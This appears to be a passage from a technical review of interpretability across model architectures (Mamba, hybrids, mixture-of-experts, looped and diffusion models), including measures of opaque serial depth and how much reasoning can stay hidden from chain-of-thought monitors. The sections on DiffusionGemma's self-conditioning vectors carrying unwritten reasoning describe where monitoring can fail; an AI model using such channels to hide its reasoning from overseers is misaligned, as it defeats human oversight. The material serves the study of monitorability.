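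The dispute is partly about whether current methods could ever reach the ambitious goal. The slow gains from larger dictionaries suggest that reaching it by scaling alone would be very expensive. In October 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski questioned whether dictionary learning can untangle the neurons within a single layer at all, though they remain cautiously optimistic about tracing features that a model spreads across several layers. None of this rules out a different method, so the limits of transcoders don't imply limits on interpretability in general.

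The pragmatic side must also show that partial tools do better than simply testing the model's behaviour, and its record is mixed. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, can reduce flattery and block certain attacks, but they often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to build them. Barez and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who studied AI agents that investigate other models. Giving these agents current mechanistic tools brought no clear gain over letting them write prompts and read the answers.

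## State-space and mixture-of-experts models compared with standard transformers

Almost all the evidence so far comes from transformers in which every layer has softmax attention and a single MLP. Many recent models change one or both. State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory, hybrid models keep attention in only some layers, and mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into many smaller ones. Whether existing explanations carry over to these models depends on the universality hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues list universality among the field's core hypotheses and transfer beyond transformers among its open problems.

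### A memory of fixed size

An attention head keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a block of numbers called the state, which never grows and which the model updates at every token. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) describes it as a compressed memory of all past inputs. Mamba-2, the version that *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) introduced, is the easiest to compare with attention. In the notation of *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), lightly adapted, each token t produces a key kₜ, a value vₜ, a query qₜ and a decay factor aₜ. The layer updates its state S and reads an output o from it:

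Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives a sum over earlier tokens, which can stand beside the one for attention:

Mamba-2: oₜ = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)(kₛ · qₜ) vₛ

Attention: oₜ = Σₛ softmaxₛ(kₛ · qₜ) vₛ

Standard transformer attention and Mamba-2 both weight each earlier token's value by how well its key matches the current query. Mamba-2 also shrinks each weight by the decay accumulated since that token, and its weights need not sum to 1.

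The larger difference is that Mamba-2 adds the values together before the query arrives. Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and the decay is 0.9. The first token stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and the second stores 2 under (0, 1). The state is then (4.5, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns 4.5. If a third token stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (10.05, 9.8). The same query now returns 10.05, of which only 4.05 comes from the first token. An attention head could avoid this mixing with a query 20 times as large, which would put over 99.9 per cent of its attention on the first token. In Mamba-2, the larger query would only multiply the mixed answer by 20.

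The original Mamba block is more complicated. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives its equations. The block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, mixes the result with those of the few preceding tokens in a short convolution, applies a nonlinear function and updates the state. It then multiplies the output by a gate and by another matrix, and adds the result back to the residual stream. Only some terms of the circuit algebra still apply to this block.

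| In a transformer | In an original Mamba block |
|---|---|
| Additive residual stream, with virtual weights between layers | Unchanged |
| Attention pattern A | No explicit pattern, though one can compute an equivalent for a given input |
| W_QK | No counterpart: keys and queries depend nonlinearly on several tokens, and the score also depends on every token in between |
| W_OV | No counterpart: a nonlinear function and a gate come between reading and writing |
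| Separate MLP layer | None: one block does both jobs |

An analyst therefore can't read token-to-token lookup tables off Mamba's weights and has to study its activations on particular inputs. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, using implicit attention matrices to choose which activations to amplify. Multiplying those activations by a constant raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models. In Mamba-130M, however, their method selected 668 of 768 candidates, so the improvement is weak evidence for any specific mechanism.

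### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can continue repeated sequences, as induction heads do in a transformer, although it has no attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to find out how Mamba-130M does this on sequences of the form A B … A. The effect ran mainly through the state in layer 17. The short convolution combined A and B, and the pair entered the state at the token after B, one position later than necessary. The researchers call this the off-by-one motif and do not know why it arises. They concluded that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, but they compared the circuits by inspection, without a quantitative measure.

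In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that an attention model and Mamba performed the same lookup differently. They trained small models to look up one of 32 key–value pairs in a prompt. To find where a model joined a key to its value, they corrupted the key, restored the original activation at one position just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer came back. In the attention model, restoring the value's position brought back the answer, so the first layer had already copied the key there. In Mamba, restoring that position had no effect, but restoring the final query's position brought back the answer, so the first layer had usually done the whole lookup.

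Within that layer, the convolution joined keys to values and the state handled retrieval. Mamba failed to learn the task when the convolution covered only the current token. The two groups therefore agree about what the convolution does. Mamba and the transformer both join neighbouring tokens and later retrieve the pair, but they do so in different layers and at different positions, so whether they have "the same circuit" depends on how detailed the description is. The architecture does not determine the mechanism. On a second task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba models trained without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's.

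Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether the convolution matters as much on other tasks, using four-layer Mamba models with about 880,000 parameters.

| Task | Change in accuracy without the convolution |
|---|---|
| Track the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects (S₃) | −12.64 percentage points |
| Track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (Parity) | −6.83 points |
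| Track how deeply brackets are nested (Dyck-2) | +4.04 points, not statistically significant |

The effect of leaving out the convolution therefore ranged from a substantial loss to no clear change across these tasks, so a researcher who tried only one of them could have reached either conclusion. Jiang trained separate models with and without the convolution, so the experiment measures how well Mamba can learn a task without it. A model trained with the convolution might still rely on it.

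Comparisons between architectures can also go wrong when analysts save the wrong activations. Standard software returns the residual stream of a Mamba block in two pieces, and saving only one of them gives the stream from one block earlier. At either end of the network, the two versions differ by over 90 per cent in relative size. Jiang had earlier found no layer in pretrained Mamba that was sensitive to deleting a probe's direction. That result came from fitting the probe to one tensor and intervening on another. With the error corrected, deleting one direction at layer 19 removed 46 per cent of Mamba's above-chance accuracy on the bracket task.

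### Matching features across architectures

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have also compared features in bulk. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokeniser and training text. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

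The best correlations between Mamba and Pythia averaged 0.74. The same procedure gave 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on one Pythia model. By this measure, changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so Mamba provided twice as many candidate matches, which may slightly inflate the average. The researchers report that searching in the other direction supports the same conclusion.

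The best-matching features were mostly simple, active on a single word, digit or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. An auditor looking for deception would need the complex features, for which the evidence of universality is weaker.

Nagaraj, Joshi, Kunder and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that 99.98 per cent of Mamba features were "aligned" with a feature in a transformer. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

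The researchers counted a feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35. The scores of all 12,288 Mamba features lay between 0.234 and 0.411, so even the closest pair disagreed on most of the tokens where either was active. They chose the cut-off after seeing this range and had no baseline from random pairs. This matters because two unrelated features, each active on half of all tokens, would score 0.33 by chance.

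Pythia's dictionary was also larger, at 32,768 features, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches. Mamba's smaller dictionary could have forced unrelated patterns into one feature. This affects the paper's main example of a difference, a Mamba feature that responds to web-address slashes, hyphens and capitalised foreign words, while its Pythia match responds only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the example a source of hypotheses. They also suggest that methods for transformers should transfer to state-space models with high fidelity. The induction results are a reason for caution, since models can share features but compute them differently.

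### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

According to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, purely recurrent models still do worse than transformers at retrieving details from long texts. The usual remedy is to add a few full-attention layers. Current open-weight hybrids include Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0-H, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and the Olmicro models. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and two of the smaller Granite models each have four attention layers out of 40.

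In hybrid models, recurrent layers can contribute to retrieval by determining what an attention layer looks up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one value. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval appeared abruptly at one attention layer, layer 19. They took the output of the three recurrent layers just before it, at the last token of a prompt about one key, and inserted it into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases. Further tests showed that these recurrent layers mainly determine the attention layer's query, and that their state holds the information about what to look up. In the terms of the circuit algebra this is Q-composition, but the recurrent layers supplying the query have no fixed W_OV that an analyst could multiply out.

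Removing the same recurrent layers would have been a misleading test, because later attention layers recovered the answer, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Accuracy after removal stayed between 76 and 100 per cent, depending on the prompt format.

Zeng and colleagues also provide the best evidence for universality among these studies, because they moved a working part between models with different types of recurrent layer. They replaced the query-building block of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors and left the weights unchanged. Granite then retrieved the right value 92 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when they removed the block and at most 28 per cent with substitutes that lacked the recurrent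 computation. The reverse swap reached 95 per cent.

Swaps between larger models had mixed results. A block from Qwen3.5-9B restored a 7-billion-parameter Granite model to 94 per cent. For the reverse swap, Qwen was cut off after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate. Its accuracy was 35 per cent with the block missing, 46 per cent with the Granite block and 75 per cent with its own block.

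*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions that take two steps to answer. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. In all twelve models tested, including both hybrids and ordinary transformers, an attention layer turned the intermediate name into the answer.

Some hybrids can also look up a fact without attention, through the recurrent layers that follow their last attention layer. The researchers tested this by overwriting the state of those layers with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new location by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. It did not change the top-ranked answer in normal operation, but an analyst who traced only the attention heads would miss this route. The architecture does not predict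 which models have it. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, while the 12-billion-parameter model from which NVIDIA pruned and distilled it does not.

### How mixture-of-experts models choose their MLPs

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with N smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. Its output is

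y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not choose. Developers like the design because it gives a model the capacity of a large network at the running cost of a smaller one. Open-weight examples include DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H come in versions that combine experts with recurrent layers.

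A circuit in a mixture-of-experts model depends on a discrete choice of which experts run. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections. For a smaller example, suppose a layer runs two of its four experts and the scores are 2.00, 1.50, 1.49 and 0. Experts 1 and 2 run, with softmax weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. If a slight change to the input raises the third score by 0.02, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and more than a third of the layer's output now comes from different weights. A gradient doesn't capture this switch, because it describes only what happens while the selection stays the same. Patching an activation can cause the same switch, and the analyst then measures a different circuit.

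Each expert also receives less data than an ordinary MLP. With 8 of 128 experts active per token, the average expert processes one token in 16, both in training and when a researcher collects activations. Training a transcoder for every expert would take about 16 times as much text to give each transcoder as many examples as it would get from an ordinary MLP, and more for experts the router rarely selects.

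Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that this division nevertheless makes models easier to interpret. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons at a time and kept the best result from any layer or, in mixture-of-experts models, any expert. They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

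Single neurons in experts often scored close to 1, much better than those in ordinary MLPs. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Size alone does not explain the result, because a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters beat a related standard model with seven times as many.

However, the comparison favours the experts. Ordinary models were probed once per layer, and mixture-of-experts models once per expert. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens routed to that expert, which Herbst and colleagues acknowledge is already a coarse filter. They started with 5,000 examples per concept, so an expert that received 6 per cent of them would have about 75 left for testing. Scores from so few examples are noisy, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be high. The filter may also leave mostly positive examples. If 95 per cent were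 positive, a probe that labelled every example positive would score 0.97.

They then labelled whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream and proposed a one-sentence description. A second model used that description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most experts scored above 0.8. Some had very narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing chemical suffixes, and one responded to Iranian administrative geography. A label based on an expert's 20 strongest passages may miss what the expert does the rest of the time.

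To check the labels, the researchers had a language model write new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word, then reviewed the sentences by hand. For an expert that completes idioms, the word might be "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. The model tested, OLMoE-1B-7B, runs eight experts per token, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router chose the expert; ranking first is better evidence. The test also measured contributions without removing any expert, so it does not meet the causal standard that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic explanations.

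Herbst and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level", though they accept that some superposition remains and advise treating the labels assigned to experts as tentative. These labels could well help an auditor decide where to look, but the labels don't show how an expert computes its output or how experts in different layers combine, both of which are needed to identify a circuit.

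### From small models to large ones

Architectures can be compared more cleanly in small models, because researchers can match the training text, tokeniser and size, and can afford to train many copies. The twelve models in *The Key Handoff* differ in training as well as architecture, so Kale and colleagues say their results cannot explain why the models differ. One well-controlled difference between small models would refute the claim that every architecture uses the same mechanism, but it is less clear what agreement between small models implies about large ones.

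Zeng and colleagues tested this directly by repeating their experiment on six sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy without the query-building layers | Answers redirected by transplanting their output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 34% | 75% |

Removing these layers impairs retrieval in the smallest model but has no effect in the 27-billion-parameter model. In models of up to 9 billion parameters, one group of recurrent layers guides all the main attention layers that retrieve the answer. In the two largest models, several groups each guide different attention layers. Transplanting any one group fails to redirect the answer, so the last two rows give results for transplanting them together. Recurrence and attention keep the same general roles at every size, but a circuit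 diagram from the small model would be wrong for the large one. The model in the last row does not follow the trend towards redundancy. It activates only 3 billion parameters per token, and Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison between ordinary and mixture-of-experts models to future work.

The largest models in any of these studies have about 47 billion parameters, while Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 because they lacked the memory to run it. They expect their findings to apply to it because its routing is similarly sparse, but nobody has repeated their tests on a model of that size.

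## Looped and diffusion language models

A standard transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes. A late layer can pass information back to an early one only through a written token, so a model must write down some of the steps in a long sequential computation. This is a large part of why a chain of thought is informative. Looped transformers and text diffusion models weaken this constraint because they can compute for much longer between readable outputs.

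### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends the residual stream through the same layers several times before producing a token. If f is a block of layers and x⁽⁰⁾ is the embedded text, then

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t = 1, …, T

and the model unembeds x⁽ᵀ⁾. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It stores the weights of 22 layers but does about as much computation as an ordinary model with 44. State-space models carry a state from one token to the next, whereas a looped transformer repeats its work on the same tokens.

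Researchers have mostly studied two looped models. Ouro-2.6B, from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that the user can repeat any number of times, and two closing layers. With 16 recurrences, Huginn performs 68 layer applications (2 + 4 × 16 + 2). Ouro's developers trained the output of every loop to predict the next token, whereas Huginn's developers trained only the final output. Huginn's core receives the opening layers' output again at every recurrence.

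Looping does not always make a computation harder to follow. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small models the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting point. Each hop depends on the one before, so the researchers knew what the intermediate results should be. In a model with four layers looped eight times, probes found successive nodes a few layers apart. Swapping in states from a prompt with a different starting node confirmed that the model used these intermediate results. When an ordinary 32-layer model solved a four-hop problem, only the starting node could be decoded in the first 25 layers, and all the remaining nodes appeared between layers 26 and 30. Researchers don't know what the intermediate results should be for ordinary text, so it is hard to run the same check on a language model.

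Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in three of four looped language models, including Huginn, each layer's output approaches its own fixed value as the model loops, and its attention pattern stops changing. The fourth, Ouro, kept changing. Once a model has settled in this way, an explanation of one pass should hold for the next, though the extra passes probably add little.

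### Revising a block of tokens

Text diffusion models start from noise and improve a whole block of text at once. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma this way from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it writes:

1. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. It runs the transformer over the whole canvas, with attention in both directions, to get a probability for every possible token at every position.
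3. It samples a token at each position. Where the model is fairly certain it keeps the sample, and elsewhere it puts in fresh noise.
4. At each position it also averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities: s = Σᵥ pᵥ eᵥ, where eᵥ is the embedding of token v. It passes this self-conditioning vector to the next step along with the tokens.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 is typical, and then outputs the most likely token at each position.

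Longer answers need several canvases, each written with the finished ones as context.

Anyone can read the tokens on the canvas between steps, but the self-conditioning vectors can carry information that those tokens don't show. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1, the canvas may show only "cat", while the vector 0.7e(cat) + 0.2e(dog) + 0.1e(fox) carries all three options forward. In principle, such a vector could hold reasoning that never appears as text.

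### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much sequential reasoning an architecture allows between readable points. The measure counts elementary operations rather than layers, because people disagree about what a layer is.

Their definition treats a computation as a circuit of gates. A gate either combines two numbers, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a function f is

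Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path through C)

where the number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table would make almost everything count as shallow. Operations that can run side by side add no depth, and summing n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, because one can add them in pairs.

The analyst then marks some points in the computation as interpretable, always including the inputs and outputs. Each marked point u is a function fᵤ of the marked points that feed into it without passing through another marked point. Opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵤ) over all marked points.

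Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps (multiply, ReLU), the second takes 4 (multiply, two rounds of addition, ReLU) and the output takes 3, for a total of 9. If people could read the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would be 6 steps. Similarly, a transformer that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought runs 1,000 passes in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, because every pass ends in a token people can read.

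Finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable, so all published depths are upper bounds. For the Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

With L layers, activations of dimension D and T tokens, the bounds grow as follows.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
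|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Conventional recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its hidden state back for K steps without writing tokens | K · L(log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No bound in these terms |

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how long a chain of steps a model could run unseen, and a model may use far less than its architecture allows. It does not measure whether anyone can read the model's activations, because that has to be decided before the depth can be calculated. A single pass of a standard transformer, for example, has a low depth, yet current methods leave much of the pass unexplained.

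### One model, two depths

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma twice, once on each assumption about its intermediate states, for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as the model it came from. The higher figure assumes that it runs all 48 steps, and in typical use the figure would be about a third of that.

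The bounds warrant some caution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, because their software gave a bound of 4,096 for a 28-layer example. But the same software gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts. Either the suggestion does not generalise or some of the bounds are loose. For the Gemma 3 models, the software's bounds were about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand, but a similar error here would be too small to explain the gap.

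### Cutting the hidden states down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested which figure applies by removing most of the information in the self-conditioning vectors. At every step and position, they kept only the most probable tokens, set the scores of all the others to a constant that preserved the kept tokens' probabilities, and rebuilt the vector from the result. If the model had been using the removed information for hidden reasoning, its answers should have got worse.

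The altered model matched the original's performance on coding, mathematics and science questions when it kept only either the top eight tokens at each position or the tokens with a probability above 0.03.

The researchers also checked whether the surviving tokens were meaningful by running the model on 800 real user prompts and comparing those tokens with the final text. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85 per cent of them, even in the first steps, matched or were similar to the final token in that position or a nearby one. The standard was generous because "nearby" meant within ten positions and "similar" meant among a token's 50 nearest neighbours. The top-eight lists contained many unrelated tokens, particularly in late steps, when the model was nearly certain of one token and the other seven were close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think the unrelated tokens are noise but could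 not rule out that they carry information.

On this evidence, the lower figure better describes DiffusionGemma as released. The researchers don't extend it to other diffusion models. Step 4 pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens, and a model with a different design or much more reinforcement learning might use its vectors differently.

They also gave monitors the finished text from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and asked them to infer facts about how each model had reached its answers. The monitors did about equally well on both. However, many of these answers ran over several canvases, and DiffusionGemma works in order from one canvas to the next, like an ordinary language model.

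### Readable states, unclear algorithm

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which is being able to read each intermediate state, from algorithmic transparency, which is knowing how the model got from one state to the next. DiffusionGemma does worse on the second. In a chain of thought, word order is a fair guide to the order of the reasoning, but on a diffusion model's canvas any position can influence any other at every step.

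They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the explanation, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. Someone reading the final text would see an answer followed by its justification, and would not see that the model had used the justification to correct the answer.

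A little earlier in the same run, the model's predictions were still split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A two-digit answer would push everything after it one position later, so the canvas held a blend of two versions of the sentence. The researchers call this sequence smearing. Here the smearing affected only spacing, but a blend of two different arguments would be hard to separate.

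Another case shows that the final text can leave out a step that mattered. The model had to continue a Fibonacci-like series and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and replaced it at the end. Only someone who saves the intermediate steps can see the 3. These are single examples, and nobody yet knows how often such cases occur or what triggers them.

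### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reach the opposite verdict on DiffusionGemma. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published in November, keep the idea of a longest unreadable path and change the test of readability. They look at where a state came from, without asking whether anyone has managed to read it. To count as readable, a point in the computation must meet three conditions:

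- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
- Nobody has since widened the range of outputs beyond tokens that got their meaning this way.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They call the result NLS depth. DiffusionGemma fails because it passes weighted mixtures of embeddings between steps, and these mixtures did not acquire a meaning in pre-training. Sheffield and colleagues think DeepMind's experiment is worthwhile, but they doubt that reading internal states can fully replace reading a chain of thought. They also expect it to work less well as models grow. A diffusion model that passed only tokens between steps would count as shallow, although they suspect its reasoning would still be harder to follow than ordinary text.

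Their circuits also differ slightly, with gates that can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers and a cap of 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and text length S, they estimate

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Looping all 60 layers four times would raise the total to 19,680. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

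A developer can work out NLS depth before training starts, which DeepMind's experiment doesn't allow. However, the measure doesn't reflect how training changes the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and want developers to report direct tests of monitorability as well. They also acknowledge as a flaw that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of some long but trivial calculations. The Redwood rule seems more useful for planning a new model, while a claim about a finished model needs an experiment like DeepMind's.

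### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Such experiments need a way to turn a hidden state into words. The logit lens, the simplest one, applies the model's last step early. If h is the residual stream at some layer, N the model's final normalisation and W_U the unembedding matrix, then

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U N(h))

The logit lens works if the middle layers of the model store information in the same directions as the final layers. Suppose a middle layer represents "Italy" along direction a, and later layers turn a into b, the direction that makes the model write "Italy". The logit lens measures b, so it doesn't detect "Italy" in the middle layer.

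The Jacobian lens, the tool that returned "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five, adds a translation from a to b. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives it in this form:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average includes effects on the same position and later ones.

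Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the lens in July 2026, used it to argue that a standard transformer has something like a global workspace. In the theory of human cognition that the term comes from, this is a limited store of information available to many mental processes at once. They found that the lens returns sensible words in a band of middle layers, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts at 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. These words name concepts the model is ready to express, whether or not it does. Changing the concepts changes the model's answers, and they matter more for flexible reasoning than for automatic tasks. In one experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another partway through the model's reasoning, and the answer changed to match in 40 per cent of trials.

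Averaging is also the lens's weakness. If later layers turn a into b on half of all prompts and into −b on the other half, the average is zero and the lens returns nothing, even though the concept matters on every prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines when the average comes close to the best possible linear readout, and attributes the gap to nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations. Both problems can get worse with more layers between the state and the output, and looping adds many layers.

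### "Italy" in Ouro and "Tokyo" in Huginn

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether the workspace and the lens carry over to looped models. They counted each use of a layer as a separate layer, which made Ouro a 192-layer network and Huginn, at 16 recurrences, a 68-layer network. They compared both with Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 ordinary layers.

The researchers tested Ouro on the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". They first fitted a lens from each layer to the final output, as one would for a standard transformer. For the first three loops, these lenses returned almost nothing but punctuation, which an auditor could have taken to mean that little was happening in those loops. The researchers then fitted a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop. The first loop now gave "boots", "footwear"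 and "shoe". The second, third and fourth gave "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt.

"Italy" was therefore present on both sides of the boundary between the second and third loops, but no lens could translate it across. When Wang and Reid translated the second loop's state into the third loop's, the concept had only about a tenth of its actual strength in the third loop. The state as a whole kept between 27 and 46 per cent of its magnitude. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because a lens translated "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen.

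The paper's proposed explanation is that Ouro's training requires each loop to end in a state that predicts the next token. Each loop therefore converts its results into something close to output tokens, and the next loop converts these into its own internal representation. The second conversion is nonlinear, so an average linear map doesn't capture it.

Interventions support this account. Exchanging one concept for another in loops two, three and four together changed Ouro's answer in 38 per cent of trials, close to Qwen's 42 per cent. Doing so in a single loop changed the answer in only 21 to 29 per cent. After a change in the second loop alone, the later loops often recomputed the original answer. Deleting a single concept in the second loop had no effect, but deleting the ten directions that best described the state there left only 14 per cent of answers correct. An analyst who tried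 only the single-concept deletion would have concluded that the second loop did not matter.

Huginn has no such boundary, but each lens works only within about two recurrences of its target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the fourth recurrence returned "Tokyo" at the second and third. A lens aimed at the eighth returned it at the seventh, and one aimed at the twelfth returned it at the tenth and eleventh. "Tokyo" is present throughout, so an analyst needs a series of lenses to follow it. Lenses for different recurrences were almost identical, so one can be used in place of another, which reduces the fitting required.

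The concept persists in Huginn because the model keeps recomputing it. When the researchers cut off the repeated input from the eighth recurrence on, answers such as "Tokyo" fell from a median rank of 11 in the vocabulary to 2,749 within one recurrence, then to chance. When they instead replaced that input with one from a different prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

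Wang and Reid conclude that looped models have a workspace, but that how it is reached depends on the architecture. They examined only one trained model of each kind, so differences in training and size may explain part of the contrast. They also note that, for every architecture, the lens cannot distinguish a concept that is absent from one the model is holding without using, because it measures influence on the output. When they asked the models to keep lists of words in mind, the lens recovered about two words or fewer.

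### When two lenses disagree

An earlier study of Huginn shows how much a result can depend on the choice of tool. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs a state through the model's two closing layers C before unembedding it:

coda lens(h) = softmax(W_U N(C(N(h))))

On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the output of the core's fourth layer as words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". At the core's first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". Neither lens is right for the whole model, and someone using only one would have called half of these states meaningless.

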